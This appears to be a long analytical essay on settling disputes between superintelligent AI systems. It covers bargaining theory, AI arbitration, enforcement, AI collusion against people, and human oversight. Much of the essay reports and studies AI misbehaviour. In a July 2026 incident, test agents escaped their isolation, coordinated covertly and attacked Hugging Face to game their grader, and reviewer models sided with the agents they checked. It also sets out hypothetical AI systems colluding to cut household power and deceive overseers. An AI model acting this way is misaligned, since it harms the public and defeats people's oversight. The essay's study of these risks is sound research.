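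A good procedure for a sale would make honesty each side's best choice when the other is honest. Each side would expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away, and no outsider would have to put in money. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that a procedure with all these properties can't always transfer the object when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The result covers direct bargaining as well as mediation. However G and F would bargain, a mediator could ask both for their true values and then bargain for each exactly as that system would have bargained for itself. If F had a reason to lie to this mediator, it would have had the same reason to bargain differently in the first place. Honest reports to a mediator could therefore produce any outcome that G and F could reach by bargaining directly.

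Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the case where each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible procedure, the sale goes ahead only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple game that achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12.

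| Value to G (seller) | Value to F (buyer) | G asks | F offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.55 | No sale |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.62 | Sale at 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Sale at 0.50 |

In the first row, both would have gained from a sale at 0.6, but each held out for a better price, so no sale took place. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be 1/6. The best procedure achieves an average gain of 9/64, or about 84% of that. It misses about 44% of worthwhile sales, but those are the ones with the smallest gains.

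*Efficient Bilateral Trade* attributes the shortfall to the fact that each side needs a reward for being honest, and the gains from trade are too small to pay for both rewards. For example, a mediator could charge F the value that G reported and pay G the value that F reported, so that neither could improve its own price by lying. But if the transformer is worth 0.5 to G and 0.8 to F, the mediator collects 0.5, pays out 0.8 and loses 0.3.

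The mediator would lose 1/6 on average, which is also the smallest subsidy that could make every worthwhile sale happen. C could pay it, but it would spend about 0.167 on average to create only 0.026 of extra value, and the rest would go to G and F. C might still be willing to pay if a missing transformer put its loans at risk.

A more intelligent mediator would face the same limit, because the parties would still have reasons to lie. The limit would no longer apply if the mediator could check what they told it. If F could prove what the transformer was worth to it, perhaps by the conditional disclosure methods described earlier, nobody would have to reward it for honesty.

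The theorem also depends on the parties being unsure whether any worthwhile deal exists. Suppose instead that everyone knows F will accept 60 units and G will accept 40, though their exact minimums are secret. A mediator can propose that split, and both will agree. A very destructive fight could therefore make mediation easier, because both sides could be sure that some particular deal was better for each of them than fighting.

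Electricity is easier to divide than a transformer, but that may not remove the difficulty. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) extended the theorem to trades in which the parties also choose an amount. It proved that, for one class of preferences, the result is biased on average towards the disagreement point. If G already held the power and F wanted to buy some, they would tend to trade too little.

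### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

By 2026, a service called an AI arbitrator handled disputes between human businesses rather than AI systems. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the service that November for two-party construction cases in which documents were the only evidence.

National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes how a case proceeds. Both sides upload their arguments and exhibits, and the AI tool summarises the case. The parties check and comment on the summary. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments, then tells the tool how to structure its legal analysis. The tool drafts a ruling, which the human arbitrator can change before issuing it. The association says it trained the tool on more than 1,500 earlier construction rulings.

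The service had produced no rulings by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributed this partly to the need for both parties to consent. The association claimed cost savings of 35–45% and time savings starting at 20–25%, but those figures came from early testing and did not measure whether the rulings would be fair. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) adds that the association itself considered the tool unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts, which would probably rule out a dispute over who caused a blackout.

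The association's Resolution Simulator, a companion tool, might be more useful to G and F. It predicts a ruling from one party's documents, and the prediction isn't binding. If both were too confident of winning, running the same simulator might bring their estimates closer. But each side could give it a different selection of evidence and become even more confident.

Courts still decide whether arbitration rulings made with AI are valid. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside a ruling because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes LaPaglia v. Valve, a US case that raised the question of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has delegated his job to it. An arbitrator whose rulings depend on courts would be little help against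 an AI system that could ignore them.

### Who the parties are, and who pays

An arbitrator in a dispute between AI systems would first have to identify the parties. G might run as 10,000 copies, some of which had started other programs to do part of their work. If one of those programs cut the power to F's depots, G could deny that the program was its own.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed several tools for this. Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. An agent ID would label each running copy and could connect it to any helpers it had created. Certificates would state what a copy could do, such as which tools it could use and how much it could do without approval.

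These tools were proposed for agents that act online, and Chan and colleagues discussed ways they could fail. Someone could steal an ID. Some properties of an agent may be impossible to verify, and a certifier may skip the checks. For example, the company TrustARC claimed to check websites' privacy policies but often didn't, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others. A superintelligence would have more ways to obtain a false certificate than a website does.

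Chan and colleagues also suggested ways to undo an agent's actions, which could work for a payment or a change to a database. However, if F had already used G's electricity, an arbitrator could order compensation but could not undo the power cuts at the hospitals.

Even when the parties are known, it may be unclear who should pay. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sorts systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. If F damaged a substation because another system sent it false data, the transport firms, F's developer and whoever sent the data could blame each other.

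### Designs for disputes between agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, designed a way to police markets in which AI agents trade for their users. AI overseers would watch transactions, enforce simple rules and pass suspicious cases to automated judges, which could freeze an account or payment while collecting evidence. Human experts would decide only the most complex, unusual or important cases, using tamper-proof records to trace what went wrong. Regulators could withdraw an agent's credentials or expel it from the market.

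The design suits a market with many small disputes, because agents may make thousands of decisions before a person can read one complaint. A dispute between G and F would be unusual and important, so it would go straight to the human experts. Freezing an account would also be much easier than shutting off a country's electricity in winter.

In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose "supervised agentic governance" for agents that negotiate licences to use articles, music and other creative work. Existing law would still apply to the agents' deals. Technical rules would require records of each negotiation and set basic terms for fair bargaining. Separate institutions would look for failures across the whole market, for instance by auditing the programs that set prices.

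Some of those failures would need no judge. In one of their examples, a seller's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's agent walks away after two. The agents can never agree, even if both owners would like the discounted price. An auditor who read both rules could quickly fix this.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) gives a harder case, an invented dispute over a €340,000 payment. An AI agent blocks the payment because of a damaging news report from 2023, and the recipient objects that the report is out of date. An automated court examines the agent's records and finds that it followed its written instructions. The court keeps the decision as a precedent until someone changes the rule. An arbitrator between G and F would also need to determine whether G broke its rules or followed a bad one, because punishing G for following a bad rule would leave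 that rule in place.

Good records do not settle every question either. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, proposed a protocol for disputes between agents that separates proof of an action from proof that the action fulfilled the contract. F might prove that it delivered a transformer on Tuesday, but the transformer might not work. The protocol is an individual draft by someone at a company in the field, not an official internet standard.

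None of these designs for agents is backed by results from real disputes. They also assume that people or institutions outside the market can shut out an agent that refuses to cooperate. That may be reasonable for an agent that buys hotel rooms, but it would be far harder to shut out the only system that can run the railways.

### Ways to enforce a ruling

A state can threaten people and companies with fines or prison, but these threats work differently on AI systems. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an AI agent or make it testify, and that an agent that breaks a contract risks little except termination. A court could fine the transport firms instead, which would matter to F if it served them faithfully but might not if it had goals of its own. Chan and colleagues mention an argument that very capable agents should one day have legal rights. If those rights included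 owning property, a court could take property from the agent itself.

The state could also act against F directly by disconnecting its computers or seizing its depots. It is uncertain whether people could still do this to a superintelligence, particularly if they needed F to deliver the food and fuel they would use during the attempt.

Other AI systems could punish F by refusing to trade with it. Suppose an arbitrator has given F only 45 units, so F would gain 5 points by fighting. If F loses 2 points for each system that refuses to trade, three refusals are enough to make it obey. But each system that refuses might also lose a point, so each would prefer to leave the job to the others. If only two refused, F would fight. The group would therefore need a way to punish members who kept trading with F, and that could require another group.

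A bond avoids some of this difficulty, because F hands over something valuable before anyone has to punish F. In the earlier example with two winters, G attacked because F would gain 30 units by breaking its promise in the second winter. If F deposited 31 points with C and was certain to lose them if it broke the promise, F would keep the promise and G could wait. If F expected to lose the deposit only three times in four, the deposit would have to be worth more than 40 points. C would also need to be strong enough to keep the deposit if F tried to take it back.

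Software could hold the deposit instead of C. *The Agent Economy* describes automatic contracts on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. One agent deposits payment for a computing task, another submits a mathematical proof that it has done the work, and the contract releases the money. The same code serves as the agreement, the judge and the enforcer. This works best when the code can check the result. To confirm that power had reached a hospital, the code would have to rely on meters, which G might control. G might also control the electricity supply to the computers that run the blockchain.

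Relying on reputation could take fewer resources than any of these. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, keeping a deal earns F 2 points each time, while cheating earns it 3 points once. If G then refuses to cooperate again, F gets only 1 point from each later dealing. F does better by keeping the deal as long as each dealing has more than a 50% chance of being followed by another. Reputation no longer deters cheating when F is about to become strong enough to do without G, or can return under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues' credentials would make returning under a new name harder.

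Lawmakers or developers could also try to build obedience into the systems. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to obey human law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) classes that paper as a legal analysis. If the law required F to accept an arbitrator's ruling, a law-following F would take its 45 units without needing to be threatened, even though a fight would give it 50 on average.

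This would be the most attractive form of enforcement if it worked, because it does not require anyone to be stronger than F. But it would have to work in every system that mattered. If G obeyed the law and F did not, F could attack while G was waiting for a court hearing. The two might also come under the laws of different countries, or each might interpret a vague word such as "reasonable" in its own favor. And G would need evidence that F really did obey the law, which is as hard to get as evidence that F would keep any other promise.

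### Who controls the enforcer

An enforcer strong enough to make superintelligences obey a ruling could also take their resources. Suppose a new system, E, can defeat either G or F. It could give G and F the shares that the arbitrator ordered, or it could keep all 100 units. A second enforcer could watch E, but it would have to be stronger than E and would need watching too.

One way to stop this regress is for the parties to control the enforcer together. Suppose the enforcer, E, has 6 units of power, the parties F and G have 5 and 4, and allies can add their power together. E can make either party obey, but F and G together have 9 units and could stop E if it tried to rob them both. However, E and F together have 11 units, so they could take everything from G and share it. The arrangement protects G only if F expects that E would attack F next, or if G has other allies.

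A narrower enforcer might be safer. E could control only a switch that cuts power to whichever side breaks the agreement. G and F would then have to trust only the switch and the rule for using it. But the switch would work only against violations that can be detected, and it couldn't respond to kinds of attack its builders didn't foresee. Giving E the intelligence and freedom to respond to those would bring back the original problem.

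If the AI systems were law-following, they would control themselves, but the regress would move to an earlier stage because everyone would have to trust whoever trained them and whoever could change the law. A government could take F's power by passing a law, and a law-following F would comply.

### Courts without a sovereign

People have sometimes managed without a supreme enforcer. In the Middle Ages, merchants from many countries traded at fairs in the Champagne region of France, where private judges heard disputes between strangers. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled how such judges could be effective even if they could not force anyone to pay. In their model, each merchant asks the judge before a deal whether the other has an unpaid judgment, so nobody will trade with a merchant who has cheated and refused to pay damages.

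This partly answers the regress. The judge supplies information, and the merchants do the punishing by protecting their own interests. The judge also has a reason to be honest, because merchants pay him only as long as they believe him. For AI systems, a shared record of broken agreements could serve the same purpose without making anyone powerful enough to rob the rest.

States have also obeyed arbitrators that could not compel them. In 1872, a tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by Confederate warships built in British yards, and Britain paid. But China rejected a 2016 ruling by another tribunal that largely favoured the Philippines over the South China Sea. Britain could easily afford to pay and wanted better relations with the United States, whereas China would have had to give up claims it considered vital. These cases suggest that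 arbitration without an enforcer works best when the losing side can tolerate the loss.

Commercial arbitration between companies from different countries is much easier to enforce, but it relies on states. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries will enforce a ruling made in another, so a company that refuses to pay may lose its assets wherever it does business. This works without a world government because each state is far stronger than the company. Rulings against superintelligent AI systems could be enforced this way only if states could still overpower those systems.

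The medieval fairs are also an imperfect model for G, F and C. A cheated merchant could easily buy his cloth from someone else. If G stopped dealing with F, it might have no other source of fuel and spare parts, and its power stations would begin to fail. G might therefore keep trading with F even if it knew that F cheated. A merchant also could not grow strong enough in a few months to take over the fair, and he had to return the next year in the same body and usually under the same name.

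The comparison would fit better in a world with hundreds of AI systems, several of which could run freight or electricity in any region. Each could then drop a partner that broke its agreements, so none would need an enforcer stronger than all the others. With only three systems, G could learn from the judge's records what F had done, but it would have no one else to deal with.

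## When AI systems cooperate at people's expense

If G and F cannot do without each other, they have a strong reason to stay on good terms, and this may harm people. All the methods described so far for settling disputes are meant to find a deal that the parties prefer to fighting. None takes into account how the deal affects anyone else.

Suppose G now wants its share of the scarce power for its own computers rather than for homes and hospitals. Households also have a guaranteed supply, separate from the 100 units in dispute. G could cut this supply by 20 units and blame a fuel shortage, but F's delivery records would show that the power stations had plenty of fuel. If F keeps quiet, G and F can divide 120 units between them instead of 100.

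A fight would still give F 50 points and G 30 on average. The deal is worth 40 points more in total, and the Nash solution splits that gain equally, so F gets 70 units and G gets 50. Suppose also that each unit households lose lowers their score by 3 points, because they lose heating when they most need it.

| Outcome | F | G | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G fight | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| They split the 100 units | 60 | 40 | 0 |
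| They cut household supply and split 120 units | 70 | 50 | −60 |
| Households pay them 30 points not to make the cut | 75 | 55 | −30 |

The cut is efficient for F and G, but it takes 60 points from households to give the two systems 20. The three together end up with 60 points, compared with 100 under the original settlement and 80 after a fight. A peaceful deal can therefore take more from outsiders than the fighters would lose in a fight. The figures don't show that people should hope for a fight, because they leave out any harm it would do to households.

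In the last row, F and G go back to the 60:40 split, and households pay each of them 15 points. All three would prefer this to the cut. But households would have to learn of the plan in time, collect the money, and trust G to keep its word once they had paid. G could also repeat the threat next month.

Rivals have made peace before in ways that harmed others. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, with no African state taking part, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. The rules helped the powers avoid fighting each other over the continent but did great harm to the people who lived there.

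G and F could make such a deal without having goals of their own. The grid company and the transport firms could order it, as members of a human cartel might, and two obedient systems would carry it out.

### Yudkowsky's claim that people could not join in

Households do badly in this example mainly because they can't take part in the bargain. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that all of humanity would be in that position in a world with several superintelligences. Given 20 of them with different goals, he expected the 20 to cooperate with each other but not with people. Setting them to watch one another would then stop working. The argument needs four premises, the last of which he left unstated:

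1. Systems with different goals can still gain by cooperating.
2. Sufficiently intelligent systems can reason about each other's code, even if they are unsure exactly what it is, so each can cooperate on condition that the other does.
3. People can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence, so they can't join such agreements.
4. The systems can offer each other more than people can offer any of them for breaking ranks.

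In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. People ask a second AI to check the designs, but it secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, without needing to know what the checker wants. The checker only has to verify the commitment, which people could not do. Alternatively, the designer could hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs, much like the joint successor that F and G might build.

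The first premise holds for most pairs of goals. It fails if one system's gain is always the other's loss, as when each cares only about being ahead of the other. People could try to build such opponents, but they would need far more precise control over the systems' goals than developers have now.

The premise that AI systems could cooperate by reasoning about each other's code has much weaker support. The proofs described earlier cover short programs, and nobody has shown that one large neural network can verify that another will keep its promises. But Yudkowsky's argument may not always need this premise. G and F deal with each other every day, so each could keep a secret bargain so that the other will agree to more.

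His reason for excluding people also applies only to deals in which they must predict what a superintelligence will do later. A customer who pays on delivery doesn't have to predict what the seller will do. Similarly, if C gave people proof of the plan to cut household supply, they could check the proof before rewarding C. C would have to trust people to reward it, but they would not have to understand C's code. *AGI Ruin* also argues that people can't tell whether a superintelligence's output will have good consequences. This problem is serious for a new machine design, but less serious for a fuel record that people can compare with what is in the tank.

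The unstated premise depends on how much the systems want. Suppose the paperclip system values half the universe at 500 points, and people offer it a reward it values at 10 points for exposing a bad design. If a failed plot would leave it with nothing, it should keep quiet whenever the plot has more than a 2% chance of success. A system with modest wants might value half the universe at only 15 points, and it should keep quiet only if the chance is above about 67%. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore most convincing for systems that always want more resources and have a real chance of taking them all.

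### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler argued nearly the opposite in *Reframing Superintelligence* and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He said that whether AI systems collude depends on their circumstances, most of which designers can choose. The table lists the conditions he gave and applies them to G, F and C.

| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | G, F and C |
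|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Three |
| If one refuses | The others can carry on | The plan fails | The cut fails if F refuses |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different | Different principals, but perhaps copies of one model |
| Communication | Free | Through a few narrow channels | Constant, because they trade |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and hard to observe | Repeated for years |
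| Knowledge of these circumstances | Shared | Not shared | Largely shared |

Drexler would have some AI systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan with the help of AI advisers, and specialised systems would carry it out in small steps while others monitored the results. The designers would give each system only the information it needed for its task and use fixed models that kept no memory of earlier cases. A deceptive proposal would have to get past every critic.

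This is a better answer to Yudkowsky's example than to the scenario of G, F and C. A checker that sees one design, knows nothing about who made it and forgets it afterwards has little chance to strike a bargain. But Drexler was writing about systems that answer questions. Systems that run electricity, freight and credit have to exchange information and deal with each other repeatedly, so they meet most of the conditions in the table that help collusion. People could still use Drexler's arrangement to watch over such systems, if the critics got accurate information about them.

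Rewarding systems for reporting collusion would add to the pressure on each one to break with the others, though Drexler did not propose this. Competition authorities already offer similar rewards. The US Justice Department, for instance, can decline to prosecute the first cartel member to confess to price-fixing.

Suppose C can work out from its loan records that G's story about fuel is false, and people offer it 15 points for proof. The cut gains G and F 20 points in total, so they can give C slightly more than 15 to keep quiet and still come out ahead. If another system knows as much as C and has the same offer, G and F would have to give the two systems more than 30 points in total, which is more than they gain from the cut.

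Having more AI systems that could report a plot helps only if they decide independently. If 20 different systems each have a 10% chance of reporting it, and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. If all 20 are copies of one model and reason in the same way, that chance could be close to 10%.

Rewards could fail in other ways. G might threaten to cut off the power to C's computers if C reported it. C might invent plots to collect the money, so people would have to pay only for evidence they could check. No reward people could offer would match half the universe, so rewards look more useful against the theft of 20 units of power than against an attempt to take over everything.

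### What would decide between them

Researchers could test the two views by planting violations. For example, they could ask several AI systems to check accounts in which another system has committed fraud, and let that system offer the checkers a share of the proceeds. They could then vary the size of the share, the reward for reporting the fraud, how freely the systems can communicate, and whether the same developer trained them all.

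Yudkowsky's view would gain support if systems from rival developers, with different goals, made secret deals despite narrow communication channels and good rewards, and did so more often as they became more capable. Drexler's would gain support if at least one checker nearly always reported the fraud, even as the bribes and the systems' abilities grew. Failing to notice collusion would be weak evidence for Drexler, because systems good at colluding would also be good at hiding it. Success with weaker systems would not refute Yudkowsky, who claimed only that the method breaks down above some level of ability.

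### Programs that keep prices high

The most carefully controlled evidence of programs cooperating at people's expense comes from studies of pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple programs sell competing products in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error, saw only the previous round's prices, and could not send messages. In the basic version of the market, a perfect cartel would charge about 31% more than competing sellers.

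Two programs ended up with about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. They had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The share of extra profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. This supports Drexler's point about numbers, but even four sellers kept more than half. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was doubtful that they would do the same in a real market.

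Language models learn much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 rounds, pairs of copies charged more than competing sellers would. When the researchers added to the instructions that undercutting a competitor usually brings in more sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The models' written plans suggested that the models kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

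Language models can also divide a market between them. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, let models choose how much of each of several products to sell. Without instructions to collude, each model came to dominate the market for a different product. G and F could do the same by staying out of each other's business, without ever mentioning an agreement.

There is also some evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In an early version of their paper, from 2020, they found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28% if both had adopted the software but did not change if only one had. The researchers had to infer from changes in pricing patterns which stations used the software, so this evidence is less certain than the simulations.

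In these studies, programs could cooperate at customers' expense without reading each other's code, as long as they interacted repeatedly and could see what the other had done. Competition law has trouble with this because it mainly forbids agreements, and two programs that react to each other's prices may never make one. However, all the programs studied had profit as their goal, and customers could respond only by buying less. The results provide little evidence about whether a system would join a secret plot when it could earn more by exposing it.

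### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated against their instructions on a much larger scale, and outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

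Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. As Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, roughly 1,200 agents used a shared message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

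The agents mostly wanted to pass their tests. Each had to break into a program through one particular flaw, but for some programs this was impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents therefore looked for a way to trick the program that marked their work, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how that program worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as wanting information about the marking program or access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents, though an agent could have several motives.

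Many agents nevertheless helped others to their own disadvantage. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn from what happened, sometimes after other agents had pressured them. Explicit trades were rare, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents taking the benefits while leaving the work to others. The agents' behavior was closer to teamwork than to the bargaining between G and F.

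Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had suggested it obeyed. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried. Some thought alerting people was not their job or saw no way to do it. Others reported problems to the message board instead.

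OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of communicating came partly from their training. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and some had carried this behaviour over to situations without the tool. Training then sometimes rewarded them for it. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. OpenAI took the system they were using offline on 5 July after finding that agents had broken into it, but the people leading the response had not realised how much the agents were communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to leave messages.

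The incident fits Drexler's account in several respects. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were therefore very similar, they could communicate freely, and the attack could continue if some refused. Their large number did little to prevent it. The incident also reveals a weakness in Drexler's proposal. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, one of the conditions that should disrupt collusion, but failed.

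The case is weak evidence for or against Yudkowsky's claim. The agents cooperated without reading each other's code, and often without knowing who had written a message. After one mistakenly posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. More importantly, both models came from one developer and had similar training, and the agents had much the same goals. Rival systems with conflicting goals might have behaved very differently. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, but these reports do not show that agents from competing companies would help each other.

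The agents also lacked protections that OpenAI uses in its products. In early tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case the company tested. These are OpenAI's own results, from agents that were not trying to get past those particular protections.

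The incident was an accidental test of using one AI model to check others. It did not test whether rewards would lead agents to report each other, because nobody had offered any. The investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. The investigators did not catch either reviewer lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

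## Why people might be unable to act as judge

If people can't rely on AI systems to report each other, they might prefer to settle disputes between those systems in person. Suppose a government sets up a court of human judges for G, F and C. To settle the dispute over electricity, the judges would have to do four things:

1. learn of the dispute while they can still affect it
2. establish what happened
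3. judge the two sides' claims
4. get both sides to obey the ruling

The court can settle a dispute only if it succeeds at every one of these steps. If it succeeded 90% of the time at each step, it would settle only about 66% of disputes. To settle 95%, it would need to succeed almost 99% of the time at each step.

A large gap in capability could make the court less likely to succeed at each of the four. Nobody can test this directly without a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from tasks where today's AI systems already work faster, argue better or know more than whoever checks them.

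### What people would lose

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals that would not come about anyway, and to reliably achieve them. A government that wants homes and hospitals to have 55 units of power is in control of that matter if it can choose this goal, change it later and bring it about, even if it does not run the grid. People could also lose this control without any AI system gaining it, for example if G and F wrecked each other's substations and nobody decided where the power went.

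Staying in control requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. For a court, sensing means learning of a dispute and establishing the facts, deciding means judging the claims, and intervening means enforcing the ruling. The judges then have to find out whether the ruling worked and, if necessary, start again.

Whoever is in control also needs what the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby called "requisite variety" in 1956, which means enough different responses to deal with whatever the environment produces. Suppose AI systems G and F can harm each other in 12 ways, each needing a different remedy. A court that can only impose fines, freeze accounts or disconnect computers can remedy at most three of them, and a more intelligent G might find a thirteenth way to do harm. The court must also act quickly enough. A thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would not keep a room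 warm, however powerful the heater, and a court that responded too slowly would likewise fail to control G and F.

Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do. A powerful heater is little help in a blizzard if its settings never let it run above half power. In the same way, people might keep the ability to switch G off but never dare to use it.

### Finding out in time

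A dispute is easier to discover than a secret deal, because at least one side has a reason to complain. If the court tended to give G more than F would, G would gain by reporting the dispute to the judges. But G might send the judges 50,000 pages of evidence, F might reply with 80,000 more, and the two might have 300 other disputes that week.

Software developers already have a version of this problem. They normally check each other's changes to a program before accepting them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

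The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures imply that for every 100 changes at the start there were 310 at the end, and the number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to roughly 99.

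The software did not obviously get worse. The company accepted about the same share of changes as before, and a slightly smaller share reversed earlier work. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. The reviewers may have been checking more than they needed to, in which case a court could also safely leave most disputes to machines. But a steady acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and a low reversal rate can miss faults because developers reverse only those they notice. Similarly, a court might overturn few decisions simply because nobody had time to read them.

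Human review has also become less common in some open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs, though weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among "fleet operators", contributors with strong signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before AI agents were in use, so automation cannot explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

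AI assistants might not be enough to help the judges keep up. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to review code were no less likely than those who didn't to struggle with the volume and pace of work. Some organisations have stopped trying to have people keep up. The software company StrongDM, for example, instructs its AI agents that people must not review code.

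A court could avoid the race by freezing the situation until it ruled, much as the exchange's five-second pause stopped the flash crash. This works when waiting does little harm. But if the country's reserve fuel lasts five days and a hearing takes ten, deciding who gets the power during the hearing in effect decides the case.

The judges could instead write the temporary order in advance. For example, they might decide that homes and hospitals will get 55 units in any shortage until the court has ruled. They could spend months on that decision, so the speed of G and F would matter much less. However, this would work only if the judges foresaw the kind of dispute that arose and G and F obeyed the order.

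### Establishing the facts

Most records of what G and F did would come from their own meters, logs and delivery reports. People could check these by installing separate meters and looking inside fuel tanks, which takes no special intelligence. Learning why a transformer failed would be much harder if G had designed it and no engineer understood the design. G could also mislead the court without falsifying anything, by handing over a million accurate readings but not the one relevant to the dispute.

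F would have a reason to point out the missing reading if it knew about it. The court is therefore most likely to learn the truth when the two sides know much the same things and want opposite rulings, and least likely when only one side has the evidence or both would rather keep it secret.

### Judging work beyond the judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge chooses between them. The method relies on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to expose.

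For example, G might submit a forecast with 10,000 lines of calculation to show that hospitals need 55 units. No judge could check all of it. But if F says that line 4,312 counts one hospital twice, the judge only has to check that line. G would expect this, so it would have a reason to avoid such errors. The method is less useful if a forecast is wrong because of thousands of small judgements that each look reasonable alone.

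*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) belongs to a body of theory that turns this idea into exact rules, with proofs that a limited judge can reach the right verdict. Its rules are meant to ensure that a debater's best strategy does not depend on what its opponent does, which is a demanding standard. The proofs apply only if the judge and debaters fit the theory's assumptions, and a tired or biased human judge may not.

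*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows, using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the stronger side's rating is d points higher, the weaker side's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). A gap of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

| Stronger side's lead | Weaker side's expected score |
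|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 36% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9% |
| 800 points | 1% |

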